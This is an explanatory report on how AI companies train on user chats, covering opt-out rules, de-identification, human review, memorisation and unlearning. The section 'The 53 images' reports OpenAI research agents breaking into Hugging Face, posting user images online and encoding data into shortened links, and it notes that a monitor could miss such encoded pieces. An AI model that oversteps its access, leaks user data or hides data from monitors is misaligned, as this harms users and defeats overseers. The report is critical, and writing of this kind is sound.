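OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons, such as a court order, or has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account. The second exception matters more for training, because a copy prepared for training may well have been de-identified and separated before the user deletes the original.

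OpenAI may still train on a ChatGPT chat that the user has archived or locked, if the data-control setting allows it. Locking a chat hides it from the sidebar and from searches.

When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from their history immediately and from its own storage within 30 days. It also promises not to use the chat to train future models. Deletion, like refusal, doesn't affect a training run already under way. However, Anthropic has a separate five-year retention period for rated chats and doesn't explain whether deleting the original conversation shortens it.

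### One user under two sets of rules

Suppose a woman has 120 conversations with a chatbot between January and June, with a setting on that allows them to be used for training. On 1 July she turns the setting off. She has another 20 conversations over the summer and gives a thumbs-down to an answer in one of them. In September she deletes a chat from March about her divorce. She uses no temporary chats, and safety software flags none of her conversations.

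| Her conversations | May OpenAI still train on them? | May Anthropic still train on them? |
|---|---|---|
| 119 chats from before July that she kept | Yes | No |
| The deleted chat from March | Only if a de-identified copy already existed | No |
| 19 summer chats without a rating | No | No |
| The summer chat she rated | Yes, all of it | Yes, all of it |
| Total out of 140 | 120 or 121 | 1 |

The rules would allow at most this many conversations in future training, and the companies may use far fewer. Either company could already have trained a model on her chats from before July, and neither setting can undo that.

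Nearly all the difference comes from whether turning the setting off also applies to earlier chats. If she had turned it off on her first day, the total would have been one under either company's rules. The date of refusal therefore matters a great deal for a ChatGPT user, and someone who refuses late may also want to delete old chats they'd rather OpenAI didn't use. For a Claude user who has turned the setting off, deleting chats adds little protection against future training, but it does start the 30-day limit on storage.

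### Other chatbots

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their answers. According to AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which uses companies' published terms, 15 of 27 AI tools trained on users' data by default as of 2 December 2026. Nine didn't, and for the other three it depended.

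Google ties training to saved history more closely than OpenAI does. Someone who turns off Gemini's activity setting also loses their saved chats and some personalised features, according to Tom's Guide. Bryme's *Three settings, three different meanings of “no”*, from a little-known website, reports that Google keeps Gemini conversations that a human reviewer has already seen, even after the user deletes them, and that the interface doesn't show which conversations these are. Bryme adds that after the setting is off, Google may still use chats, with help from human reviewers, to answer the user and to protect its services.

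Tom's Guide found that Microsoft trains by default on personal Copilot conversations, including voice, but not on those in the work version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Personal users can opt out for future conversations. Microsoft says it removes personal identifiers before training and doesn't train on uploaded files, which it deletes after 30 days. It can still train on what a user and Copilot write about a file. AI Policy Log lists Microsoft Copilot as not training by default, but it may be describing the business product, or Microsoft may have changed its rules between July and December. Personal users can check the "Training on conversation activity" setting.

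Americans who use Meta AI have no simple switch for opting out of training. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom can submit a formal objection, which Meta has to review. In the United States, Tom's Guide found only a form for people whose personal data has appeared in an AI answer, with no guarantee that Meta will act on it. Meta says it doesn't train on private messages between people, but it can train on what they write to Meta AI. The hearts in Meta's experiment came from conversations with Meta AI.

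Grok users who don't want their data used for training have to turn off two settings. One covers their conversations with Grok, and the other, on the social network X, covers their public posts and interactions there. If they turn off only the first, X can still supply their posts for training. X can also supply posts by people who have never opened Grok.

The guides also disagree about Claude. Tom's Guide calls its training setting an opt-in and Bryme says Anthropic trains only if the user allows it, but AI Policy Log lists Claude as training by default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, agrees with AI Policy Log. New users choose when they sign up, and existing users had to make a choice in 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude, so whether the setting is opt-in or opt-out depends on how Anthropic designed the screen where users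 choose.

The table gives the rules for personal accounts in the second half of 2026. A dash means the sources in that row cover training but not storage.

| Service | Trains by default? | What refusal covers | Retention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | New conversations | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI, November; OpenAI, December |
| Claude | Disputed; users choose on a screen | New and earlier chats, in future training | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training copies and rated chats | Anthropic, July; Anthropic, August |
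| Gemini | Yes | Chats, at the cost of saved history | Chats seen by reviewers survive deletion | Tom's Guide, July; Bryme; AI Policy Log, December |
| Microsoft Copilot | Disputed | Future conversations | 30 days for uploaded files | Tom's Guide, July; AI Policy Log, December |
| Meta AI | Yes | No switch in the US; objection in the EU and UK | — | Tom's Guide, July |
| Grok | Yes | Future chats; X posts need a second setting | About 30 days for private chats | Tom's Guide, July |
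| DeepSeek | Yes | See the checker's opt-out steps | — | AI Policy Log, December |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | See the checker's opt-out steps | — | AI Policy Log, December |

The evidence for the last six rows is weaker than for ChatGPT and Claude because it comes from guides rather than from the companies. Menus and terms also change quickly, so the company's current page is the most reliable source.

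### Complaints that the switch turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, complained that OpenAI kept re-enabling the setting that allows training on their chats. The person who started the discussion said they had switched it off, noted the date and later found it on again. Another said they had switched it off the week before, and a third reported finding it on after resubscribing and updating the app. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collected these accounts along with those of several people, notably in the European Union, who said their settings had stayed off for months or years.

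An OpenAI employee replied on the site that the company takes great care over privacy and goes well beyond its legal obligations, but didn't explain the reports. That week, Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI issued a stronger denial of a different complaint. The developer Edoardo Contente had argued that having both a switch in the app and a request form in OpenAI's privacy portal made it look as if one refusal might not be enough. Sottiaux called this "flatly false" and said the two were independent ways to opt out and the company respected either. OpenAI's documentation supports him on that, but whether the switch reverts is a separate question.

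There are enough reports of changed settings to take seriously, but they contain too little evidence to prove a fault. People who find their setting changed are more likely to post than people who don't, so a discussion can't show how common the problem is. Some users may have misremembered their choice. Others may have turned training off while signed out. OpenAI saved that choice only in the browser they used, so training would still be on in other browsers. An update or a change of plan might also reset the setting, which would be a fault, though not a deliberate one. The AI Downside found no evidence that the changes were deliberate.

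If the switch reverted to on, it would be serious for anyone affected, because OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. Chats held while the switch was wrongly on could remain available for training after the user turned it off again. Under Anthropic's rule, turning the setting off again would cover those chats too. A cautious ChatGPT user can both turn off the switch and submit the portal request. OpenAI says either is enough, but if the two are independent, the request should still stand after the switch reverts.

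### What an outsider can check

A user can check whether a setting is on or off and keep dated screenshots of it. Someone with technical knowledge can also inspect the ChatGPT code that runs in the browser. In *Bug fix*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one participant did this after a marker called "isOptedOut" caused concern. The marker appeared to control whether the browser remembered account details, and the participant found nothing linking it to the training setting. However, OpenAI uses its own computers to select which conversations to train on, so users can't check that selection by inspecting the browser code.

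Asking OpenAI for a copy of one's data has a similar limit. The export can show the chats still attached to an account, but OpenAI would have trouble finding a user's chat that it has de-identified and separated from the account.

A more direct test would be to type an invented sentence into a chat with training off, wait for a new model and see whether it can complete the sentence. If it could, and the sentence had appeared nowhere else, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained on the chat. Failure would show very little. Suppose a company ignored every refusal but picked only 1 per cent of chats for training, and a model could reproduce 1 per cent of the planted sentences it had trained on. The chance of catching the company with n sentences, each in its own chat, would be

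1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^n.

With 100 sentences, the chance is about 1 per cent, and it would take roughly 30,000 to reach 95 per cent. The true rates are unknown and could be lower, because developers often mask users' messages during post-training.

To verify that a company obeys its users' settings, someone would have to compare the record of their choices with the conversations in its training sets. An auditor or a regulator might get the access to the company's systems that this requires, but a user will not. A smaller step would be to show users a dated history of every change to the training setting in their accounts. That could have settled most of the arguments on Hacker News, though it wouldn't show what OpenAI trained on. Some of Anthropic's business customers hold the logs and encryption keys themselves, so they depend less on its promises about what it keeps, although they still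 have to trust it while it processes their requests.

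## What happens to a conversation before it reaches training?

Before a company trains on an eligible conversation, it copies the text, unlinks it from the user's account, masks names and numbers, and decides whether to use it. People may read the conversation during this process. These steps make a chat harder to trace, but masking software misses some identifiers, and people can be identified from a story they tell even if it doesn't name them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted users' images online, taking them from data the company had already prepared for training.

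Suppose the only vet on a small island asks ChatGPT to help her write to an insurer about a back operation. Her message contains her name, phone number, email address, policy number and the date of the operation. Her training setting is on, so OpenAI may use the chat.

### From storage to the training set

The original chat stays in the vet's history until she deletes it. OpenAI says in its August 2025 privacy sheet that it separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before using them to improve its models. It converts text into tokens without indexing them by person. A developer who opened the training set should therefore find a letter to an insurer with no account attached.

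In the sheet, OpenAI doesn't state what share of eligible chats it selects, how it selects them, or any limit on how long it keeps the separated copies. Anthropic sets a five-year limit for its own copies. OpenAI mentions human reviewers in its guidance on data controls, but not in the sheet.

The order of the steps is also missing. Reviewers would see the vet's telephone number if they read her chat before masking, but only a label if they read it afterwards. The order also affects selection. To cap the number of prompts from each account, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a developer must know which prompts came from the same person. It must therefore either select chats before separating them or keep a code that groups each person's chats together. If it kept such a code, anyone who identified the vet from one chat would have identified her in all of them.

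Meta has published more about selection. For its character chatbots, it removed near-duplicates and picked a varied sample. This is sensible practice for training, but it favours unusual conversations, which are also the easiest to trace to a person. The island vet's letter is more likely to be kept than the thousandth request for a banana bread recipe.

Researchers at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and had to read multiple documents for each company's model. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that only some of the six say they de-identify personal information before training, and that some allow people to review chats for training purposes. A user could not follow one conversation from start to finish using these documents.

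### How Privacy Filter masks a message

In April 2026, OpenAI released a version of its masking tool, Privacy Filter, as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI had already described the tool in its 2025 privacy sheet and uses a fine-tuned version in its own work.

Older tools look for fixed patterns. A simple rule can find an email address by its @ sign, but no simple rule can tell a private person's address from a shop's. Privacy Filter began as an ordinary language model, which had learned from context how people use words. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels each token. The resulting model uses the words on both sides of a token to label it, and labels the whole text in one pass.

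It looks for eight kinds of information: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Because a name or number often takes up several tokens, each label also marks whether a token begins, continues or ends a stretch of private information, or makes up the whole of it. Eight kinds with four positions each, plus one label for ordinary text, give 33 labels.

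A second step, called span decoding, turns these labels into complete stretches of text to mask. Suppose a telephone number takes up three tokens. The model gives the first a 90 per cent chance of beginning the number and the third a 90 per cent chance of ending it, but thinks the middle one slightly more likely to be ordinary text, at 55 per cent against 45. Taking the likeliest label for each token would leave part of the number exposed. The decoder, a constrained version of a standard method called the Viterbi procedure, considers only sequences in which every stretch that begins also continues to an end. Masking all three tokens scores

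0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36,

while treating all three as ordinary text scores at most 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.006. The filter therefore masks the whole number.

Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million are active at a time. It can read up to 128,000 tokens at once. It is small enough for a company to run on its own computers, so unmasked text doesn't have to be sent to an outside server.

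Masking also removes useful information. In OpenAI's example, an email about a product launch, the filter replaces the launch date and a project file number as well as the names and contact details. Neither the date nor the file number obviously identifies anyone, and without the date, the email used for training no longer shows which deadline the writer was discussing. Developers can adjust the filter to mask more or less, but catching more real identifiers generally means masking more harmless text.

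### What the accuracy figures imply

OpenAI tested the filter on a public benchmark, PII-Masking-300k, found errors in the benchmark's labels, and published results for both the original and a corrected version. Recall is the share of real identifiers that the filter masks, and precision is the share of masked items that are real identifiers.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 94.04% | 98.04% |
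| Corrected benchmark | 96.79% | 98.08% |

OpenAI made the corrections itself, which is a possible source of bias, but they raised recall, the figure that matters most for privacy, by only 0.04 percentage points. Precision rose by 2.75 points, because the corrections mostly concerned text that the filter had supposedly masked by mistake.

With a recall of 98.08 per cent, the filter would miss about 192 of 10,000 identifiers. It would catch the other 9,808 and, at the corrected precision, would also mask about 325 pieces of text that it should have left alone. For a single identifier this is a good result. But a conversation often contains several, and one missed name may be enough to identify somebody. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance that a conversation with five identifiers would keep at least one of them is

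1 − 0.9808^5 ≈ 9 per cent.

The vet's message has five. For a long conversation with twenty, the chance would be about 32 per cent.

However, misses are unlikely to be independent. A filter that fails to recognise an uncommon surname may fail every time the surname appears. Fewer conversations would then contain misses, but each of those would expose more. At the extreme, about 2 per cent of conversations with five identifiers would keep all five and the rest would keep none. People whose names the filter handles badly would face most of the risk, and OpenAI warns that performance may vary with language, script and naming customs.

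These figures also come from tests of the released model on benchmark text, and training conversations may be harder or easier to filter. In one specialised field, fine-tuning raised the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54 to 96 per cent. OpenAI's in-house version may therefore do much better on ChatGPT conversations than the public one would, but the announcement includes no results for it.

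OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends keeping human review for sensitive legal, medical and financial work, where mistakes do more harm. People bring the same subjects to chatbots, so the advice applies to much of what the filter has to clean. Following it is awkward, though, because a person who checks the masking has to read the conversation.

### Why a story can identify someone without a name

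Even if Privacy Filter works perfectly on the vet's message, the letter to the insurer will still show that the writer is the only vet on the island and recently had a back operation, so anyone who knows the island can identify her. None of the filter's eight categories covers a job, an employer, an illness or a family relationship. De-identification removes the details that point directly to a person, whereas anonymisation has to leave nobody identifiable by any reasonable means.

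Ordinary details can also identify a person when combined. In a country of 60 million people, a detail that applies to one person in a thousand leaves 60,000 candidates. A second, unrelated detail that is equally rare leaves 60, and a third will usually leave one person at most. Someone asking for advice might easily mention three such details, for example an unusual job, a rare illness and twins born abroad.

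Until recently, somebody trying to find the person had to patiently pick out useful details, search for people who fitted them and rule out the wrong ones. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave this work to language models. Their system extracted revealing details from what a person had written under a pseudonym, searched a second collection of profiles for people with similar details and compared the best candidates more carefully. They tested it on tasks where they already knew the right answers, such as matching Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles.

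At its best, the system correctly matched 68 per cent of people, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model matched almost nobody at that precision. Among 1,000 people, that would mean about 680 correct identifications and 76 false ones, and the false ones could also do harm. The researchers also gave an agent internet access, and it identified participants in interviews about AI that Anthropic had published without their names.

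These results don't measure the risk for a typical ChatGPT conversation, because the people in the matching tests had written a lot and the system needed a second profile to match them with. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula may contain nothing to search for. But when a chat contains a personal story, developers can no longer assume that identifying who wrote it would take hours of skilled human work.

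It also shows why it helps to separate a user's conversations from each other as well as from the account. The vet might mention the island in one chat, her operation in another and a quarrel with her brother in a third. Someone who had only the third chat would have trouble tracing it to her. Anthropic's rule against combining a rated conversation with the user's other chats gives some protection, but not when a single conversation contains all these details.

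A developer could remove the story too, by deleting jobs, places and illnesses. The vet's request would then be so vague that a model would learn very little from it about writing to insurers. The developer could instead rewrite the details more carefully, such as by turning the island vet into a dentist in a small town, but would need to check that the new version no longer identified her and still made sense.

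### Who reads the chats

A person who compares two answers usually has to read the conversation that led to them. At OpenAI, that person may be an employee or a contractor. Beebom's *In Today's AI Race, Don't Gamble with Your Digital Privacy* reports, citing Google's privacy page, that human reviewers read and annotate Gemini chats. Tom's Guide's comparison of chatbots' privacy names human review as a concern. Anthropic's 2026 system card doesn't make clear whether the company's paid workers see users' conversations.

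In August 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contractors who had reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots. They had found the work through Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the contractors saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They also said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients.

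Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see and instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across. Both accounts can be true, since a company can limit what reviewers see and still leave names in many chats. Four contractors' accounts can't establish how often this happened across Meta's projects. But their comparison with other clients suggests that companies can remove more of this information before review and that some do.

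Some of the details may have been there because contractors needed them to judge how well a chatbot uses information about a person. But they would rarely need a telephone number, and a made-up first name would usually work as well as the real one.

When outside reviewers are used, a user also has to trust more organisations. The vet chose to give her message to OpenAI. If a contractor reads it, she also depends on the contractor's discretion and on the security of the firm that hired them. The theft of data from Mercor in March 2026 showed that such firms are targets. Removing her name from the account record does not hide it from a reviewer or a thief if she typed it into the message and the filter missed it.

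### The 53 images

Until 2026, the obvious risks to a stored training set were careless staff and hackers. OpenAI then discovered another risk in its own research systems. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models using unintended methods to solve hard tasks. The company began searching its records for similar behaviour, working backwards month by month.

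On 25 September OpenAI announced that agents in its research environment had also sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. Most of the data didn't come from users, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But in 53 instances found so far, agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, called it the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

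Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that before OpenAI trains on data from ChatGPT accounts whose settings allow it, the company removes account details and then uses a version of Privacy Filter to take out names, contact details and account numbers. Although this process was in place, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 user images from such accounts. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data" and said that it happened before the company introduced new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

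The links to the images were unlisted, so they didn't appear on the hosting sites' public pages. That made strangers less likely to find them, but anyone with a link could probably open the image. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) notes that an unlisted link doesn't keep an image secure. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest at the time of the announcement.

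OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports that the company also didn't name the sites hosting them. Oreskovic counts 53 images in total, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the 53 cases might be 53 users, each with several files. The news agency AFP asked whether the images contained sensitive information and got no immediate answer.

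Images are also harder to de-identify than text. The public version of Privacy Filter works only on text, so it could mask a name in a caption but couldn't blur a face, a street sign or the label on a medicine bottle. OpenAI may handle images differently internally, but the process Constantin describes includes nothing designed for faces or surroundings. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company's anonymised data might still contain identifying details and might leak while models were processing it.

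#### Nobody to warn

Companies usually tell the people affected by a leak, but OpenAI says it can't link the images to user accounts, so it could not warn their owners individually. Separating the images from accounts protected users from being identified, but it also kept them from learning that their pictures were online. If the vet had uploaded a photograph of her scar, she couldn't know whether it was among the 53.

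A company could keep a key that connects each training record to its account, and allow very few people to use it. After a leak, the company could look up the owners and warn them. It could also remove a training copy when a user deleted the original chat. But a hacker or an agent that obtained the key could connect every record to a person. For text full of personal stories, that might be worse than being unable to send a warning. The choice is less clear for photographs, because a face can identify someone even without a key.

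Removing the account number from a copy of an image may not fully separate it from the user. If the user hasn't deleted the chat, OpenAI still has the original in their history and could in principle search for a match. It may have altered the copies so that a search would fail, or ruled out searching because it would mean looking through millions of people's private files.

#### Keeping training data away from agents

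The agents could reach the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training process. The OpenAI statements quoted in these reports don't give a reason for the uploads, but there could be an innocent one that has nothing to do with the people who took the photographs. An agent may have needed a link to a picture so that an outside tool could analyse it, and an image-hosting site provides one within seconds.

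De-identification reduces what someone can learn from a record, but it wasn't designed to stop the record from leaking. The agents had the files and an internet connection, so the leak didn't depend on a model memorizing its training data, which is a separate risk.

A developer can avoid that combination in two ways. It can let agents work on user data only in an environment with no internet connection, or it can give connected agents invented or public data instead of users' files. But an agent that will later book flights or search for sources has to practise on the internet or a good imitation of it, and artificial images may not prepare a model for the blurred and badly lit ones that people upload.

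OpenAI says it has improved its training and evaluation processes, tested its systems for ways that data could escape and added monitoring. Monitoring alone would be a weak defence, because a monitor that checks for photographs leaving the system could easily miss one that an agent had broken into encoded pieces. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had created nearly a million shortened web links in July. The links carried encoded pieces of information that together could work as a computer program. Oreskovic notes that any connection between the links and the images is unclear.

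The records of what agents did are also too large to check quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of petabytes of activity logs (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the company expected its review to take months. The figure of 53 covers only what OpenAI had found by late September, so it could rise.

Opting out or using a business account would normally have kept new images out of this data, but neither protects a file that someone gives directly to an agent. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, told Axios that an agent working for a company could plausibly reveal sensitive information while following an employee's instructions, even though the company had never agreed to let anyone train on that information.

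## Can a trained model reveal or forget what users typed?

The 53 images leaked from files that OpenAI had stored for training. A trained model can also reveal some of its training text, even if nobody gains access to the files. The risk depends heavily on how the developer used a conversation. A user who later opts out of training can keep a chat out of the next model, but developers have no practical way to prove that they have removed it from a model already trained on it. Differential privacy is the protection with the firmest mathematical basis, but it works only if the developer applies it during training, and it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

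### Two tests for memorisation

Each batch of training examples changes a model's parameters slightly, but the model doesn't keep a searchable archive of the text. Most of what remains is general, such as how letters to insurers usually begin. Sometimes, though, a model memorises a particular example, which means someone can use the model to reproduce the example or detect that it was in the training data.

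In extraction, the model outputs text from its training data. This would happen if the island vet's letter went into training and the model gave her policy number to a stranger who asked for a similar letter. In membership inference, an observer who already has a text works out whether the developer trained on it. This can work because training tends to make a model assign higher probability to the texts it has seen. Membership inference can reveal private information even though the observer already has the text. If a developer had fine-tuned a model on messages to a debt-advice service, linking somebody's message to the training set would show that they had asked for help with debt.

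Researchers also have to rule out lucky guesses, since a model can complete "Yours" with "sincerely" without revealing anyone's letter. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, therefore compared each model with a control model that had never seen the examples. They gave both models the start of an example and counted it as memorised only if the tested model's continuation could be turned into the original with single-character edits totalling at most a tenth of the original's length, and the control's could not.

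### How the risk differs by stage

The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, had a large model write 6,554 Python programs for tasks such as encryption. They put invented file paths that looked personal, such as one containing the name Megan Collins, into 1,489 of the programs. They then used the programs at different stages of training and tested what the finished models could reproduce. Most of the experiments used Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

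| How the developer used the programs | Ordinary programs memorised | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| As examples to imitate | 17.6% | 50% |
| To train a reward model, which then trained the main model | 0.9% | 0% |
| To train the main model directly on preferences | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

Data used to train the reward model rarely reached the main model, because the main model receives only the reward model's scores, not the answers that people rated. The reward model had clearly learned from the programs, since it scored the personal file paths much higher than the others, but the main model still didn't reproduce them.

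Direct training on preferences removes that barrier. The method in the third row, which is related to direct preference optimisation, left about twenty times as many ordinary programs memorised as the reward-model method. The comparison isn't exact because Pappu and colleagues used different models, from Google's Gemma family, for the direct method. Still, people who compare answers can't tell which method the developer will use.

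Models memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of practice prompts after 70 passes through the data, and the rate stayed below 1 per cent in tests with the larger Gemini Pro. Even a low rate can affect many people, because if 0.5 per cent held for a million users' prompts, 5,000 would be memorised.

Material that a model memorised while imitating examples often survived later stages of training. In one test, a model had memorised 319 ordinary programs after fine-tuning, and 43 to 47 per cent of them were still memorised after reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract says that a majority persist, slightly more than this test found.

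The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Weakening it made the model reproduce fewer of the personal file paths it had already memorised, but memorise more of its practice prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced the file paths in 54.8 per cent of cases. The figure was the same with a strong penalty (a β of 0.5), but fell to 46.8 per cent at 0.1 and 12.6 per cent at 0.005. In a run with the weakest penalty, the model eventually answered everything with "#", the sign that starts a comment in Python, apparently because the reward model had learned to give comments high scores. Developers therefore can't simply lower the penalty to protect privacy.

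These rates don't transfer directly to a chatbot. The researchers drew the personal paths from a list of only 100, so each appeared in about 15 programs, whereas the vet might give her policy number once. They also gave the model the beginning of each program, which a stranger wouldn't have. The ranking of the stages is more useful. If it applies to chatbots, a thumbs-down that only trains a reward model exposes a user much less than a conversation that the model learns to imitate.

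Masking the user's messages during imitation helps protect them, but it doesn't protect details that the reply repeats. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) examines bots that make bookings. Their developers never train them to reproduce what customers typed, so an attacker can't extract the original messages. But the bots learn to produce a short record of each request, and an attacker may be able to extract a record with a customer's telephone number, restaurant and dinner time.

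### Evidence from newer models

Later work found more post-training data in models than exact matching had suggested. For *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, and searched its fine-tuning set for the closest match to each. They compared meaning as well as wording. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options. A standard text comparison would have missed this match, and the researchers estimate that such methods undercount memorisation by at least a factor of ten.

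The right way to measure whether a model reveals private information depends on what the text contains. For example, the training data might include a letter in which the only vet on an island gives her telephone number and mentions her back operation. If a model reproduces the letter with two digits of the number changed, the number is useless to a stranger. If it says in new words that the island's only vet had a back operation, she is as identifiable as before. Counting exact matches would miss this rewording, while comparing meaning might count any letter about a back operation as a match.

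Barbero and colleagues also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning could repeat some of its practice questions word for word. This surprised them, because this kind of training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to predict the questions. Many of the questions became more probable after training, with one rising from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Pappu and colleagues had found little memorisation of practice prompts, but the two results are compatible, since a low rate of memorisation still leaves some examples to find. The questions were mathematics problems, not private messages. The researchers also found with OLMo 2 that models memorise an example more readily when similar ones appear earlier in training. The method doesn't directly apply to closed models such as ChatGPT, because their users have less control over the input.

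Preference data is also vulnerable to membership inference, according to *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026). *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested this kind of attack on models trained directly on preferences, using 1,000 comparisons from the training data and 1,000 others. Each comparison consisted of a request, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Someone would need all three to run this test on a chatbot user's rating, so the people most likely to run it are those who already have a copy of the data.

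### Has a chatbot repeated somebody else's chat?

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a deployed chatbot reproduced another user's conversation from its training data. The closest evidence is from 2023, when researchers extracted training text from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Reveal Personal Information From Real People, Google Researchers Show* reports that 16.9 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, which came from dozens of real people. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI had already trained the model with human feedback, which often explicitly discourages repeating training text.

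The researchers confirmed that the information was real by finding it in text from the internet. Private chats aren't on the internet, so the researchers couldn't have recognised one this way. The experiment therefore shows that a commercial chatbot could leak its training data, but gives no evidence either way about users' conversations. OpenAI could run a better test, because it can compare a model's output with the chats used to train it.

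The South Korean chatbot Iruda, also called Lee Luda, sent real people's messages to strangers, though it probably hadn't memorised them. Iruda played a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. Its developer, Scatter Lab, built it from private KakaoTalk messages that people had submitted to its dating-advice apps. Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that the chatbot gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains that Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages and also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda selected its replies. Iruda could therefore repeat a stored message exactly without having memorised it.

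Most known leaks of chats have had simpler causes than memorisation. In March 2023, according to Futurism, a glitch in ChatGPT showed some users other people's conversations. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported that an exposed storage area belonging to the service 302.ai contained more than 144,000 AI chat logs, though nobody had confirmed that criminals accessed them. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that focusing too narrowly on memorisation draws attention away from problems such as misleading consent and what a system can infer about a person. On present evidence, users have more reason to worry about stored copies of their chats than about a model repeating them.

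### Why a later refusal doesn't reach a finished model

Deleting a file from a training set doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Each example slightly changes many parameters, and later examples change the same ones again, so no part of the model holds only the vet's data. The companies' deletion rules therefore apply only to future training.

The sure way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her chat. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^24 operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, retraining takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and costs about $8 million. A developer that collected deletion requests and retrained monthly would spend about $100 million a year on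 one model, not counting the cost of testing each new version.

A chat used only in post-training would take much less retraining to remove, because the developer could start again from a saved copy of the pre-trained model. OLMo 2's examples to imitate came to about 1.3 billion tokens, while its pre-training text filled 22.4 terabytes, probably several trillion tokens. The developer would still have to repeat the later stages and the safety tests, and consider any other models trained on the first one's answers. Barbero and colleagues trained new models on text extracted from older ones and recovered much of the original performance, which suggests that a model can pass on part of its training data through its answers.

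Machine unlearning covers methods for removing an example's influence without full retraining. In one approach, the developer prepares for deletions by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If the vet asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on her chat, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The removal is as certain as with full retraining, because the other 19 models were never trained on her chat. But 20 models trained on a twentieth of the data each will generally perform worse than one trained on all of it, so this approach suits small models better than a leading chatbot.

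Developers usually try to make a large language model forget text by training the finished model a little more so that the text becomes less probable. They can then check that the model no longer produces the text in a particular set of tests and still performs well on other tasks, but they can't rule out that another prompt, or a short round of further training, would bring the text back. For some simple statistical models, mathematicians can prove that the result of removing data is nearly indistinguishable from retraining without the data, but no comparable proof covers a chatbot-sized model trained in the ordinary way.

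Both approaches require the developer to find the person's data first, which is difficult if the data has been de-identified. Scatter Lab went further and decided to discard Iruda's whole database and the trained conversation model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

### Differential privacy

Instead of removing a person's influence afterwards, a developer can limit it during training. Differential privacy compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

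P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

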